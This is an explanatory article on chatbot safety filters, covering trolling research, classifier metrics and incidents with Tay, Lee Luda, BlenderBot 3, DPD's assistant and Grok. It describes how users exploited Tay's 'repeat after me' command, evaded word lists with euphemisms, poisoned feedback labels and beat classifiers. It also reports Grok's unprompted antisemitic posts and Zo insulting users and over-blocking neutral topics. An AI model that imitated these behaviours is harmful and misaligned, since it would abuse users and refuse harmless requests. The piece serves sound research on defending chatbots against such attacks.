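# Abuse of public chatbots and forum trolling as reasons for dialogue safety filters

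## What trolls, chatbots and safety filters are

A dialogue safety filter, or safety classifier, is a program that labels messages between a person and a chatbot as safe or unsafe, so that the system can block or replace the unsafe ones. One common argument for building these filters is based on how users behave. The abstract of *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) cites the detection of trolls in public forums and the release of chatbots to the public as examples that show the need to guard against "adversarially offensive behavior on the part of humans".

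The two examples involve different kinds of abuse. The source cited for trolls is Galán-García and colleagues' 2016 study of troll profiles on Twitter, which dealt with a case of cyberbullying, so people were the targets. The source cited for chatbots is Wolf and colleagues' 2017 commentary on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in March 2016 and soon shut down because of its offensive output. In that case, users' hostility mattered mainly because of what it led the chatbot to write. One filter may not solve both problems.

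### Trolling

The word "troll" comes from fishing, where it means to drag a baited line behind a boat. Its online sense arose on Usenet, a network of text discussion groups older than the web. Donath (1999), in *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, described trolling there as "a game about identity deception" that most of the players never agreed to play. The troll poses as an ordinary member of the group, then posts something likely to start a fight. In one case from spring 1995, a newcomer to the wedding groups responded to posts about balloons and home-printed invitations with stern rulings on etiquette. The newcomer's posts infuriated some readers even while they were formally polite, and she later turned to name-calling. Trolls derail discussions, spread bad advice and make groups suspicious. Donath noted that honest newcomers who ask naive questions are then accused of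 trolling.

Herring, Job-Sluder and colleagues (2002), in *Searching for Safety Online*, adapted criteria for trolling from a website devoted to it: the sender appears sincere, the messages aim to draw predictable or angry replies, and they waste the group's time in futile argument. They applied these criteria to a man they call Kent, who disrupted a feminist web forum for almost eight weeks. Kent met all of them but was an imperfect example of a troll, because he declared his hostility to feminism at the outset while insisting that he wanted an honest debate. Herring and colleagues also distinguish trolling from flaming, which is open insult, but concede that the two often merge in practice.

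Hardaker (2010), in *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication*, based her definition of "troll" on how forum members used the word. She searched 186,470 posts made over nine years to a Usenet group about horses and sorted more than 2,000 uses of "troll" and related words. She found four themes, which were deception, aggression, disruption and success. Members judged a troll's success by whether anyone took the bait. In her working definition, a troll claims to sincerely want to belong to the group but really intends to cause disruption or conflict for his or her own amusement. Other people cannot observe that intention, so accusers could be wrong. Hardaker found one person in the whole collection who openly declared an intent to troll, and the rest was mostly accusation and denial.

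Later writers disagree about how much malice the word "trolling" implies. Sanfilippo, Yang and Fichman say in *Managing Online Trolling* that not all trolling is deviant, and Shaw treats trolling and harassment as separate issues in *Still 'Searching for Safety Online'*. In chatbot research, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "troll" in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* for people who behave badly towards bots. One type they simulate, the "lazy troll", just labels messages unreliably, perhaps by mistake.

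In both forums and chatbot conversations, a troll is a person who takes part in order to provoke, disrupt or corrupt the conversation. Corrupting it includes feeding false information to a system that learns from its users. This definition doesn't require trolls to act for amusement or use a false identity, since nobody needs one to insult a machine. It excludes users who are merely lazy, because they have no such purpose. A provocation is a user's deliberate attempt to make a chatbot say something offensive.

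Purpose also separates trolling from similar behaviour. Hate speech is defined by its content, which expresses prejudice against a group, and its author may be sincere. The etiquette expert of 1995 could troll without expressing any prejudice. Ordinary rudeness is often unintended, as when a speaker misjudges how much politeness an occasion requires. Deliberate rudeness is closer to trolling, but in Hardaker's account a deliberately rude person wants the insult recognised, whereas a troll hides the intent. Spam is as irrelevant and unwelcome as many troll posts, but it usually serves commercial gain, and its senders presumably don't want to annoy anyone. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015) groups trolling with flaming, bullying and harassment as antisocial behaviour. Its study of users banned by moderators from three news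 sites excluded anyone whose posts contained web addresses, to keep link spammers out of the sample.

All this makes trolls hard for a program to detect from text alone. In 2019 Dinan and colleagues asked paid workers to count a message as offensive if it would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Hate speech, sincere rudeness and crude trolling all fail that test, but a polite troll passes it. Ouled Dlala, Attiaoui and colleagues, who tried to detect trolls in question-and-answer forums, warned of the opposite mistake in *Trolls Identification within an Uncertain Framework* (2015), where a victim who argues endlessly with a troll can end up with a troll's score. Detecting offensive messages and detecting trolls are therefore separate tasks, although Dinan and colleagues cite detecting trolls in their abstract as a reason for detecting offensive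 messages.

### How a chatbot comes to produce offensive text

A deployed chatbot is a conversational program open to the public. Most of the chatbots in this literature are neural networks that learn to reply by imitating large amounts of human conversation. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried to make a base model safer after it had been trained on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit. Such a system can produce offensive text because it repeats the user, learned from bad data, or keeps learning from users after release.

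Repetition is the oldest of these faults. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot of the 1960s, matched patterns in what users typed and repeated their own phrases back to them. Xu and colleagues observed that their neural chatbots also frequently copy the input. A bot may also agree with a hateful remark, which *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) calls the "yea-sayer effect". A filter that examines only the reply will miss this, because "I agree with you!" is harmless without the hateful statement before it.

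A chatbot that imitates large internet datasets picks up the abuse in them and may amplify it, so it can be offensive even when the user does nothing to provoke it. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues call this the "instigator effect" and name it after Tay, which is a slightly odd choice because hostile users contributed to Tay's downfall. Filtering the data only partly solves the problem. Dinan and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Cercas Curry and Rieser that a model trained on semi-automatically filtered data produced less offensive output but still responded badly to abuse. One explanation, suggested by Xu and colleagues, is that a model trained without any offensive language doesn't learn how to handle it and may copy it.

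Developers have good reasons to keep training a chatbot on user feedback after release. Paid workers are expensive, and conversations with real users are closer to those the chatbot will have. Ju and colleagues divide the people who supply this feedback into trolls and helpers. Helpers talk to the chatbot in good faith and label messages correctly. One of the simulated trolls sends only offensive messages and marks them all safe. If a developer trains on those labels, the damage reaches other users, because they all talk to the changed model.

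Repetition and corrupted learning both depend on user input, but bad training data can cause problems whatever users type. A chatbot would therefore need some check on its replies even if all its users were civil, so abuse by users cannot be the only reason for filtering.

### Where a filter can sit

A safety classifier is a trained model. Its developers collect messages that people have labelled and train a network to reproduce the labels. The network outputs the probability that a message is offensive, and the system flags the message if that probability is above a threshold the developers set. In 2019 Dinan and colleagues took BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and trained it further on about 115,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The data had labels for six kinds of toxicity, including threats, insults and identity hate, which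 the researchers merged into one "offensive" class.

Developers can put such a classifier in four places, including on the user's message and on the bot's reply. A classifier on the user's message lets the system decline to engage before the chatbot has composed an answer, though it will miss a provocation in innocent-looking words. A classifier on the reply can catch offensive text whatever the cause. A chatbot with a separate classifier in either or both of these positions is a two-stage model. In Xu and colleagues' version, the system gives a stock reply or changes the subject when the classifier flags a message. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence for AI systems that carry out tasks, treats the check on the reply as the last barrier before the user, which can stop a bad response even after an attack has influenced the system.

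Developers can also use the classifier to clean the training data. Xu and colleagues tried deleting individual examples that triggered the classifier and, in another version, deleting everything by any author if more than 12% of that author's posts triggered it. They stress that the cleaning has to cover the huge initial dataset, because a model trained on offensive language there can still use it after later training on cleaner conversations.

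User feedback is the remaining place, and a harder one, because the user supplies both the message and the label. Ju and colleagues split the feedback into parts, trained models on some parts and used them to predict the labels in the others. When a prediction disagreed with the user's label, they treated the label as suspect. They could then discard single suspect examples (message-level detection) or judge each example together with everything else its author had sent (user-level detection). Several messages from the same person may reveal a purpose that a single message seldom does.

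Developers can improve a separate classifier without changing the chatbot, but it needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open-source chatbot can leave the classifier off. Because of these drawbacks, Xu and colleagues would rather have a chatbot that needs no screening. They tried to build one by using the classifier during training to identify unsafe exchanges and substituting safe responses for the chatbot to learn from. The finished chatbot runs without the classifier but still depends on how well the classifier judged the training exchanges.

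Chatbots built since that period still use the two-stage design. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes classifiers built from large language models as the dominant kind today, and traces them to Llama Guard, a 2023 model that checks both users' messages and replies. *TRACE* (2026) reports that one current family, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. That is about ten times the size of the 2019 Wikipedia set. The range of content to block has also grown. *Persona Guardrail* includes leaked confidential information and invented capabilities as well as harmful language.

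### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a filter when most messages are harmless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are offensive, and the filter flags 160 messages, 80 of them correctly.

| | Offensive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 820 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 out of 160, or 50%. Recall is the share of offensive messages that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The 80 harmless messages it flags are false alarms. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. The filter makes 80 correct flags and 820 correct passes, so it is right on 900 of 1,000 messages, or 90%. A filter that flags nothing is also 90% accurate, because it correctly passes all 900 harmless messages.

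F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 ≈ 62%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two, and a filter can't easily get a high score by doing well on only one. If 10% of messages are offensive, a filter that flags every message has 100% recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of those is 55%, while F1 is 18%. A filter that flags nothing has zero recall and, by convention, an F1 of zero. Moving the threshold trades precision against recall, because a stricter filter catches more offensive messages but also raises more false alarms. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match an operator's priorities.

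The choice of measure can hide differences between classifiers. On the Wikipedia comments, Dinan and colleagues' BERT classifier reached 85.3% precision and 81.5% recall on the offensive class in 2019, for an F1 of 83.4%. Its "weighted F1", which averages the scores for the offensive and safe classes according to how common each class is, was 96.7%, mostly because about nine comments in ten were safe and safe comments are easy to recognise. A simpler classifier trailed by twelve points on the offensive-class F1 but by only two on the weighted F1. Dinan and colleagues rightly preferred the offensive-class figure. Researchers still use F1 in this field. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, compares current filters by their F1 on safe and unsafe labels.

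Even a well-chosen score can change with the share of messages that are offensive. In 2019 Dinan and colleagues built their own test sets with one offensive message in every ten, to match the Wikipedia data. Suppose the filter in the worked example is used on a chatbot where only one message in a hundred is offensive, and it performs as well on each kind of message as before. Out of 1,000 messages, it now catches 8 of the 10 offensive ones and wrongly flags about 88 of the 990 harmless ones. Recall is still 80%, but precision has dropped from 50% to about 8%.

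## How users have provoked public chatbots since 2016

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. The company described the project as research into "conversational understanding". Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and planned for it to find and imitate more patterns as it talked with the public.

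Tay had some protection. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology published two days after the launch, head of research Peter Lee wrote that his team had built in a good deal of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions one of these protections, a set of prepared replies on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014. These replies acted as a kind of filter, but only for topics that someone had thought of beforehand.

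Tay gathered more than 50,000 followers and sent over 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours. At roughly a hundred tweets a minute, no team could have read them all before they went out. Some praised Hitler, some blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and one wished death on feminists. Microsoft began deleting the worst of them and took Tay offline on 24 March. New America notes that Tay's tweets also added to the harassment of public figures, including a feminist critic of video games.

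Much of the hostility came from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), which reconstructed the day from tweets and forum threads, dates the first thread about Tay to 11 a.m. For nearly six hours the board's users baited the bot more or less at random. At about 4.50 p.m. a Twitter user found that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on the board.

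Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. It admitted a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility, but it didn't name the vulnerability. "Coordinated" describes the last hours of the day better than the first. The trolls also needed less organisation than the word implies, because one person found a command and another posted it where interested people would see it.

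The blog Exploring Possibility Space disputes Microsoft's account on other grounds. Its author suspects that "repeat after me" was left over from development, when engineers wanted to feed the bot text by hand, and that ordinary software testing should have caught it. The author concedes that this is an outsider's guess, made without seeing the code. If the guess is right, Tay is weaker evidence for safety classifiers than it seems, because the obvious fix would have been to delete the command.

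Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online once, on 30 March, while testing it. Fortune (2016) reported a tweet about smoking drugs in front of the police, but no racist ones this time. Without any provocation from users, the bot then got stuck replying to itself several times a second, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft made the account private.

### How much of the offence Tay had learned

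Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) called it near-impossible to determine exactly what had gone wrong with Tay, although its title blames users, as does the familiar story that trolls taught Tay to be racist. The published accounts rely on screenshots and selected tweets, and none sorts all 96,000 tweets by cause. Nobody outside Microsoft can therefore say what share was copied, learned, or unprovoked.

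*Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016) reports, from a search through Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest simply repeated what a user had dictated. The number of dictated tweets may be higher than the screenshots suggest. Exploring Possibility Space points out that some news stories used screenshots the trolls themselves had posted, which could leave out the preceding instruction and make a dictated tweet look spontaneous.

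CNNMoney reported that some users also tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful remarks. Tay captioned pictures too, and Smerity observed in *TayAndYou* that it had only a few captions for faces, which users could exploit. In one case, Tay captioned a photograph of a Nazi leader with admiring slang that was offensive only because of the picture.

Some replies seem to have needed no provocation. The Verge found that, within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also declared its love for feminism. It was just as inconsistent about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, and nobody had dictated either of those replies. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes a similar experience. Tay had failed to say which of two pop singers it preferred, so the reporter, in a conversation with another user, teased it by doubting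 that it could summarise an encyclopaedia entry. Tay answered with a tweet accusing one of the singers of rape. The reporter's remark was perhaps a little rude, but it wasn't an attempt to get an offensive answer.

It is harder to tell whether Tay learned any of this from trolls, and writers disagree about one tweet. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum presents this as proof that the bot had absorbed the trolls' language and was now using it unprompted. Exploring Possibility Space treats it as an ordinary blunder by a program that strings together associated words from a large body of text, and notes that the tweet is much less foul than the dictated ones. The second reading seems more plausible, because Hitler, atheism and totalitarianism appear together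 in many online arguments unrelated to Tay.

Smerity suggests that the replies nobody had dictated may also have come from the data Microsoft used before the launch. One of Tay's wittier answers duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and Smerity argues that many of the replies that drew attention, clever or offensive, were near-copies of old messages. On this account, Tay was toxic before any trolls used it and may not have learned from its users at all. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, described it as a kind of search engine. Neither source proves much alone, but both are consistent with these replies.

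By contrast, *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) says that Tay added the phrases it repeated to its vocabulary, and that it went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody within minutes. The paper's own table puts those two tweets more than twelve hours apart. The order of the tweets doesn't show learning either, since trolls who discovered a copying command halfway through the day would have produced the same sequence. *Exploring Possibility Space* also claimed at first that Tay reused dictated phrases, but withdrew the claim the same day after its author looked for examples and found none.

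Copying is therefore the best-documented cause of Tay's worst tweets, and bad training data is a reasonable explanation for much of the rest. Microsoft designed Tay to learn, so some learning may have happened, but citing Tay as a bot that trolls corrupted through learning relies on the least certain part of the story. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot is a better example, though only an anecdote. It turned racist a day or two after going live, and the change was traced in the logs to one vitriolic user. Months later, after many other conversations, it was less racist but still relapsed occasionally.

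### XiaoIce and Zo

Microsoft already had a bot in China called XiaoIce. CNNMoney wrote that it worked much like Tay and that 40 million people were using it "without issue". The figure came from Microsoft, but "without issue" was CNNMoney's wording. Rivas and colleagues instead give the number as 40 million conversations, which would be much less use than 40 million users.

XiaoIce also learned from the public but did not fail as Tay did, which suggests that such learning is not enough to ruin a chatbot. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because the two bots differed in language, platform and audience, and New America adds that XiaoIce operated where speech is more restricted. Its users may have been less hostile, or censorship may have removed hostile material before it reached the bot. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent withdrew XiaoIce from its messaging service QQ after the bot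 gave unpatriotic answers, which counted as a serious offence in China.

Microsoft released Zo, Tay's English-language successor, in December 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company designed Zo to shut down conversations about contentious subjects such as politics and religion. If a user persisted, Zo insulted them and left the conversation.

Even so, in July 2017 Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent during a chat about healthcare. The block on users' topics did not prevent this because the reporter had not raised religion. The block also stopped harmless conversation, since Zo refused to discuss even neutral mentions of the Middle East. Microsoft kept Zo running until 2019, much longer than Tay.

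### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. More than 750,000 people used it in under three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). The company had trained it on about ten billion messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. Couples had submitted those messages to Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app, which estimated how much affection one partner felt for the other.

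Users on several forums soon traded advice on drawing Luda into sexual conversations. Scatter Lab had a list of banned words, but Asia Business Daily reported that some users got around it with euphemisms. Hateful replies were easier to get. When a user mentioned lesbians, Luda answered that it hated them and found them disgusting. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) describes a similar reply about Black people. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service on 11 January 2021.

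Kim Jong-yoon, chief executive of the company behind Luda, said in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) that earlier products had made it obvious that people would treat the bot in unacceptable ways. He later told Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the developers had drawn up the list of banned words from biased and violent words in conversations with some 2,000 people during a six-month pilot. About 820,000 people eventually used the bot, and they found many such words that the testers hadn't.

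A longer word list would not have solved the problem, because Luda's reply about lesbians expressed hatred in everyday words. Kim made the same point to Chea with a sentence about disliking "that person", which may be innocent or discriminatory depending on who the person is. A word list can't distinguish the two cases, but a classifier that takes the preceding message as input might.

News reports disagreed about whether users had taught Luda its prejudices. The Diplomat wrote that users were training it to produce hate speech through a personalisation feature. Scatter Lab said that the offensive language came from the original data. Kim told The Korea Herald that the bot would not immediately learn from its conversations, and gave this as a reason why the case was not a repeat of Tay. The company's account is more convincing, partly because it embarrassed the company by tracing the fault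 to messages that Scatter Lab had collected and failed to clean. Under either account, users could still steer a conversation without changing the model.

Luda's users appear less uniformly hostile in *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) than in screenshots. The paper covers 609 conversations that users had posted on a Luda forum full of people experimenting with the bot. Annotators classed 309 of them as tests of the bot and 300 as ordinary chat. Of the tests, 109 were technical, 70 asked for the bot's views on social issues, 59 tried to "tame" it or treated it as a sexual object, 51 involved hate speech or harassment, and 20 sought private information. These counts can't give the share of hostile users, because people post the conversations they think are worth showing.

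Scatter Lab focused its repairs on the data. It erased the old databases, asked Science of Love users for fresh consent, and had three people check each piece of training data for discrimination. It also redesigned Luda to compose new sentences rather than reproduce ones from the database. Kim said the company would also train the bot on the hostile messages, which is close to adversarial data collection, except that the attackers were unpaid. Regulators meanwhile ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $90,000) for misusing personal information, which a filter against offensive language would not have prevented.

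### BlenderBot 3 and a parcel company's assistant

Meta's researchers had studied provocation for years before the company opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. They added safety classifiers and a word list to the bot, and users had to agree not to deliberately provoke it into making offensive statements. Some sent hostile messages anyway. Within days, journalists published conversations in which the bot claimed that Donald Trump was still president and suggested that Jews might control the economy.

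Meta left the demonstration running. It called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that developers need public tests to make such systems robust. It planned to train later versions on what users sent. Early feedback covered about 260,000 of the bot's messages, and users flagged 0.11% of them as inappropriate. That rate is low, but it amounts to nearly 300 messages, and a few were enough for journalists to write about. The case is useful because the bot had a modern filter. Most of what got past it was politely worded conspiracy theory, without the slurs that classifiers detect easily.

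In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to trace a missing parcel through the online assistant of the delivery company DPD. The bot couldn't help him, so he amused himself by getting it to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. It also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the assistant's AI component.

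Beauchamp deliberately tried to make the chatbot swear, so his requests were provocations, but he had started the conversation as a customer with an ordinary problem. A system that sorted users into trolls and helpers at the start of the conversation would have classified him as a helper.

### Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on X, formerly Twitter, when users mention its account. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In one widely shared thread, it linked a surname to an antisemitic trope while commenting on an account that had celebrated children's deaths in floods in Texas. xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", apparently meaning a filter on its replies.

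Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. On 12 July xAI explained in more detail that a change to the code around the model had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok to be blunt without fear of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the instructions, not the underlying language model, made the bot susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. The company removed the old code and published its new instructions.

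The two explanations overlap, because a bot instructed to match a user's tone will be easy to manipulate. But they differ on who was to blame, and the timing favours xAI's explanation. Users had presumably tried to bait Grok before July, but the offensive posts coincided with a change the developer had made. Manipulation also doesn't explain every post. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, without any earlier bigoted post in the thread, and persisted while several users objected.

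In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa without provocation, in reply to users who had only asked questions about unrelated subjects. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions.

Around the start of 2026, users began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs that other people had posted, and Grok published the altered images on X. In January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The victims were the people in the photographs, so this abuse resembles the harassment of forum members more than the baiting of Tay. A classifier that checked only the text of Grok's replies would have missed the altered images.

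### What a filter on replies could have stopped

Users or developers can trigger four of the weaknesses in these cases: the bot repeats the user, agrees with the user, learns from users, or follows bad instructions from its developer. Luda's main fault was a fifth, bad training data. Several of the bots had more than one weakness.

| Weakness | Main cases | What a filter on replies could have done |
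|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user | Tay | Stopped most of the dictated abuse |
| Agreeing with the user | Tay, BlenderBot 3, DPD's assistant, Grok | Stopped swearing and open hatred, but missed mild agreement unless it also read the user's message |
| Learning from users | The hobbyist's bot; disputed for Tay and Luda | Blocked the offensive replies, but left the model corrupted |
| Developer's instructions | Grok | Stopped open hatred, if the filter did not follow the same instructions |
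| Bad training data | Luda, probably Tay | Stopped explicit replies, whether or not anyone had provoked them |

Repetition is the easiest of these weaknesses to filter, because the tweets users dictated to Tay were openly abusive. It also needs a filter least, because developers can disable it. MIT Technology Review reported advice that Microsoft should have given Tay canned answers to certain words, and added that the company should have stopped the bot from repeating comments at all.

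A chatbot's agreement with a provocative user is harder to filter. A word list would have caught the DPD assistant's swearing, but its rude poem about the company contained little that a safety classifier would flag as unsafe. The caption on the Nazi photograph would have passed any filter that didn't analyse the image. BlenderBot 3 had classifiers and still showed the same limit.

A filter on replies acts too late to protect a bot that learns from its users. It can stop the hobbyist's bot from posting a racist remark, but the model keeps producing such remarks, and any that the filter misses reach the public. CNNMoney noted that Microsoft had cleaned public data for Tay, but apparently not what the bot picked up after launch. To prevent this kind of damage, developers have to check the material before the bot learns from it.

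A separate classifier would probably have recognised Grok's praise of Hitler, whatever the bot's instructions were. But the same company writes the instructions and sets the filter's threshold, and a developer that wants its chatbot to answer even when the answer could offend people may not want a strict filter.

Tay posted so many tweets that even a decent classifier would have made many mistakes. If, say, 1% of its 96,000 tweets were offensive, the filter in the earlier worked example would have let 192 offensive tweets through and blocked about 8,450 harmless ones.

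## Three views of what the incidents call for

Researchers have drawn different lessons from Tay and the incidents that followed. Some conclude that developers should train filters on deliberate attacks. Others put the responsibility on companies that release software that learns from the public. Still others think focusing on provocation is too narrow, because chatbots also do harm by agreeing with users or giving them bad advice. These groups overlap. Emily Dinan, a researcher at Facebook, was the first author of both the 2019 paper on attack-trained filters and a 2021 paper on the wider range of harms. Both papers cite the commentary that blames Tay's developer.

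### Training filters on attacks

Dinan and colleagues based their 2019 argument on how hostile users behave. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Some users enjoy causing harm and go to great lengths to avoid detection.
2. They will therefore search for weaknesses in any program that screens messages.
3. Classifiers trained on ordinary toxic comments have weaknesses that are easy to find.
4. A classifier learns to withstand attacks only if its training data includes attacks.
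5. Developers should therefore pay people to attack their filters, and train the filters on the results.

The support for these steps is uneven. Dinan and colleagues base the claim that trolls enjoy trolling on a 2014 article by Jonathan Bishop about how the mass media portray trolls, which is indirect evidence of what trolls feel. They base the claim that trolls try to avoid detection on a 2010 study of trolls on Wikipedia. But the argument doesn't depend on enjoyment, because bored or politically motivated users put the same pressure on a filter if they keep trying after it stops them.

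The claim that ordinary classifiers are easy to fool has much better support. Earlier researchers had fooled existing detectors, including Perspective, Google's tool for scoring the toxicity of comments. Dinan and colleagues then asked paid workers to write offensive messages that a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments would mark as safe. Workers could earn up to five points in a round, with two tries for each point, and averaged 4.56. The classifier therefore gave almost no protection against people trying to beat it, despite its high F1 on Wikipedia comments.

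Profanity appeared in 13 of 100 sampled messages from workers who wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat, but in none of 100 sampled messages from workers who succeeded in beating one. The successful attacks relied more on figures of speech and on facts a reader must know to understand the insult. A classifier trained mostly on blunt insults has had few examples of these to learn from.

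The method comes from computer security, where one team writes a program, another tries to break it, and the first fixes the flaws the second finds. Dinan and colleagues hypothesized that classifiers need attack data, then tested this. Classifiers trained on attacks withstood new ones better than classifiers trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages, but this result does not establish how long the protection lasts.

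In that experiment the attackers wrote the offensive text themselves, as forum trolls do, whereas people who provoke a chatbot want it to write the offensive text. Xu and colleagues therefore argued in 2020 that developers should also collect attacks on the chatbot. They asked workers to chat with a bot for 14 turns while trying to draw unsafe replies from it, and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe.

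The workers' behavior fits the claim that attackers look for weaknesses, and trolls may well behave the same way. Many workers began with profanity, which existing classifiers easily caught. When new instructions steered them away from it, their messages became less offensive but drew more unsafe replies from the bots. Workers also succeeded more often late in a conversation than at its start, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to workers learning that particular bot's weak points. Those who did well on their first attempt were more likely to come back for another.

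A critic can accept all of this and still deny that the incidents show a need for attack-trained filters. In most of them, the protection was crude or missing, so users didn't have to get past a good classifier. Better classifier training data would have been an odd first fix for Tay's copying command, Luda's uncleaned data or Grok's altered instructions. BlenderBot 3 comes closest to a real test because it had classifiers, but most of what got past them was politely worded conspiracy theories.

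Defenders of this view can answer that attackers turn to subtler methods once developers fix the crude faults, as the paid workers did when profanity stopped working. That seems likely, but it is a prediction about future attacks, and the cases researchers usually cite for it don't test it. The argument is more convincing as advice on building a filter than as an explanation of what went wrong with Tay.

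### A burden of care for software that learns

In their abstract, Dinan and colleagues cite Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's commentary on Tay, *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), which is mainly about developers. The three had been writing about the ethics of artificial agents since 2008, and they saw Tay as a failure of the kind they had warned about. They define "learning software", their subject, as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions.

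Miller and colleagues begin with ordinary software, whose code stops changing when its developers release it. Those developers understand it well enough to trace an error to its cause and fix it. Learning software keeps changing after release, often inside a neural network that nobody can read. Even the most competent developers can't understand it as well, so they can't be confident about how it will behave. Miller and colleagues conclude that anyone who releases such software to the public must expect it to go wrong and prepare for that beforehand, which they call "an additional burden of care". Shutting Tay down within a day doesn't meet that burden, because Microsoft was reacting to harm it should have prevented.

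This changes the meaning of Microsoft's apology, in which the company said a vulnerability had been exploited. Miller and colleagues think learning software always has this sort of vulnerability, so its discovery should have surprised nobody. Their other example involved no attack. In 2015 Google Photos, which they describe as learning from its users how to label pictures, labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas.

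They set out four imperatives for developers of software that learns from the public:

- Developers should control the environment in which the software first learns. Microsoft could have recruited volunteers, regulated what they said to the bot, varied one thing at a time and recorded how the replies changed.
- Governments should pass better laws to protect the public, and something like a university's institutional review board, which vets research on people, should examine all such software. A board would probably have objected to Tay. The reason for outside review is that the people at risk may never have agreed to take part. The example is a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, where the driver had chosen to use the system but the driver of the truck it hit had not. (Autopilot was not learning software, as they acknowledge.)
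- Developers should be unusually open about the software, above all about what they don't know. A review board can't judge the risk without this.
- Developers should add safeguards and tests beyond those for other software. The list includes more safety features, longer preparation before release and "more filtering".

Miller and colleagues also argue that Microsoft could have denied the attackers an audience by having staff monitor Tay for at least its first 24 hours. The public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers, unable to tell whether they had corrupted the bot, would probably have decided that it was immune. This kind of monitoring takes away a reason to attack, whereas a filter makes an attack harder. The argument fits Hardaker's finding that members of a Usenet group judged a troll's success by whether anyone took the bait. Miller and colleagues add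 that nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the company noticed the tweets itself or acted only when the public complained.

The plan would have worked only if somebody had checked Tay's tweets before they went out. Tay posted too fast for people to do this alone, so Microsoft would have needed a filter as well. The plan also would not protect a bot that talks to people in private. Luda's users could see at once from its replies whether a provocation had worked, then share the results with an audience on a forum.

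Miller and colleagues are closer to the advocates of filters than their emphasis suggests. Their example of responsible learning software is Candid, a social media app that scored users' posts and withheld any that passed a cut-off. The software learned from the public but did not publish text of its own. They suggest that Candid could also let users appeal, so that its developers could use borderline cases to guide its learning. Apart from the appeals, this is a safety classifier on users' messages. Miller and colleagues differ from the advocates in requiring the developer to show first that the software is fit to interact with the public at all, and they treat filtering as one safeguard among many.

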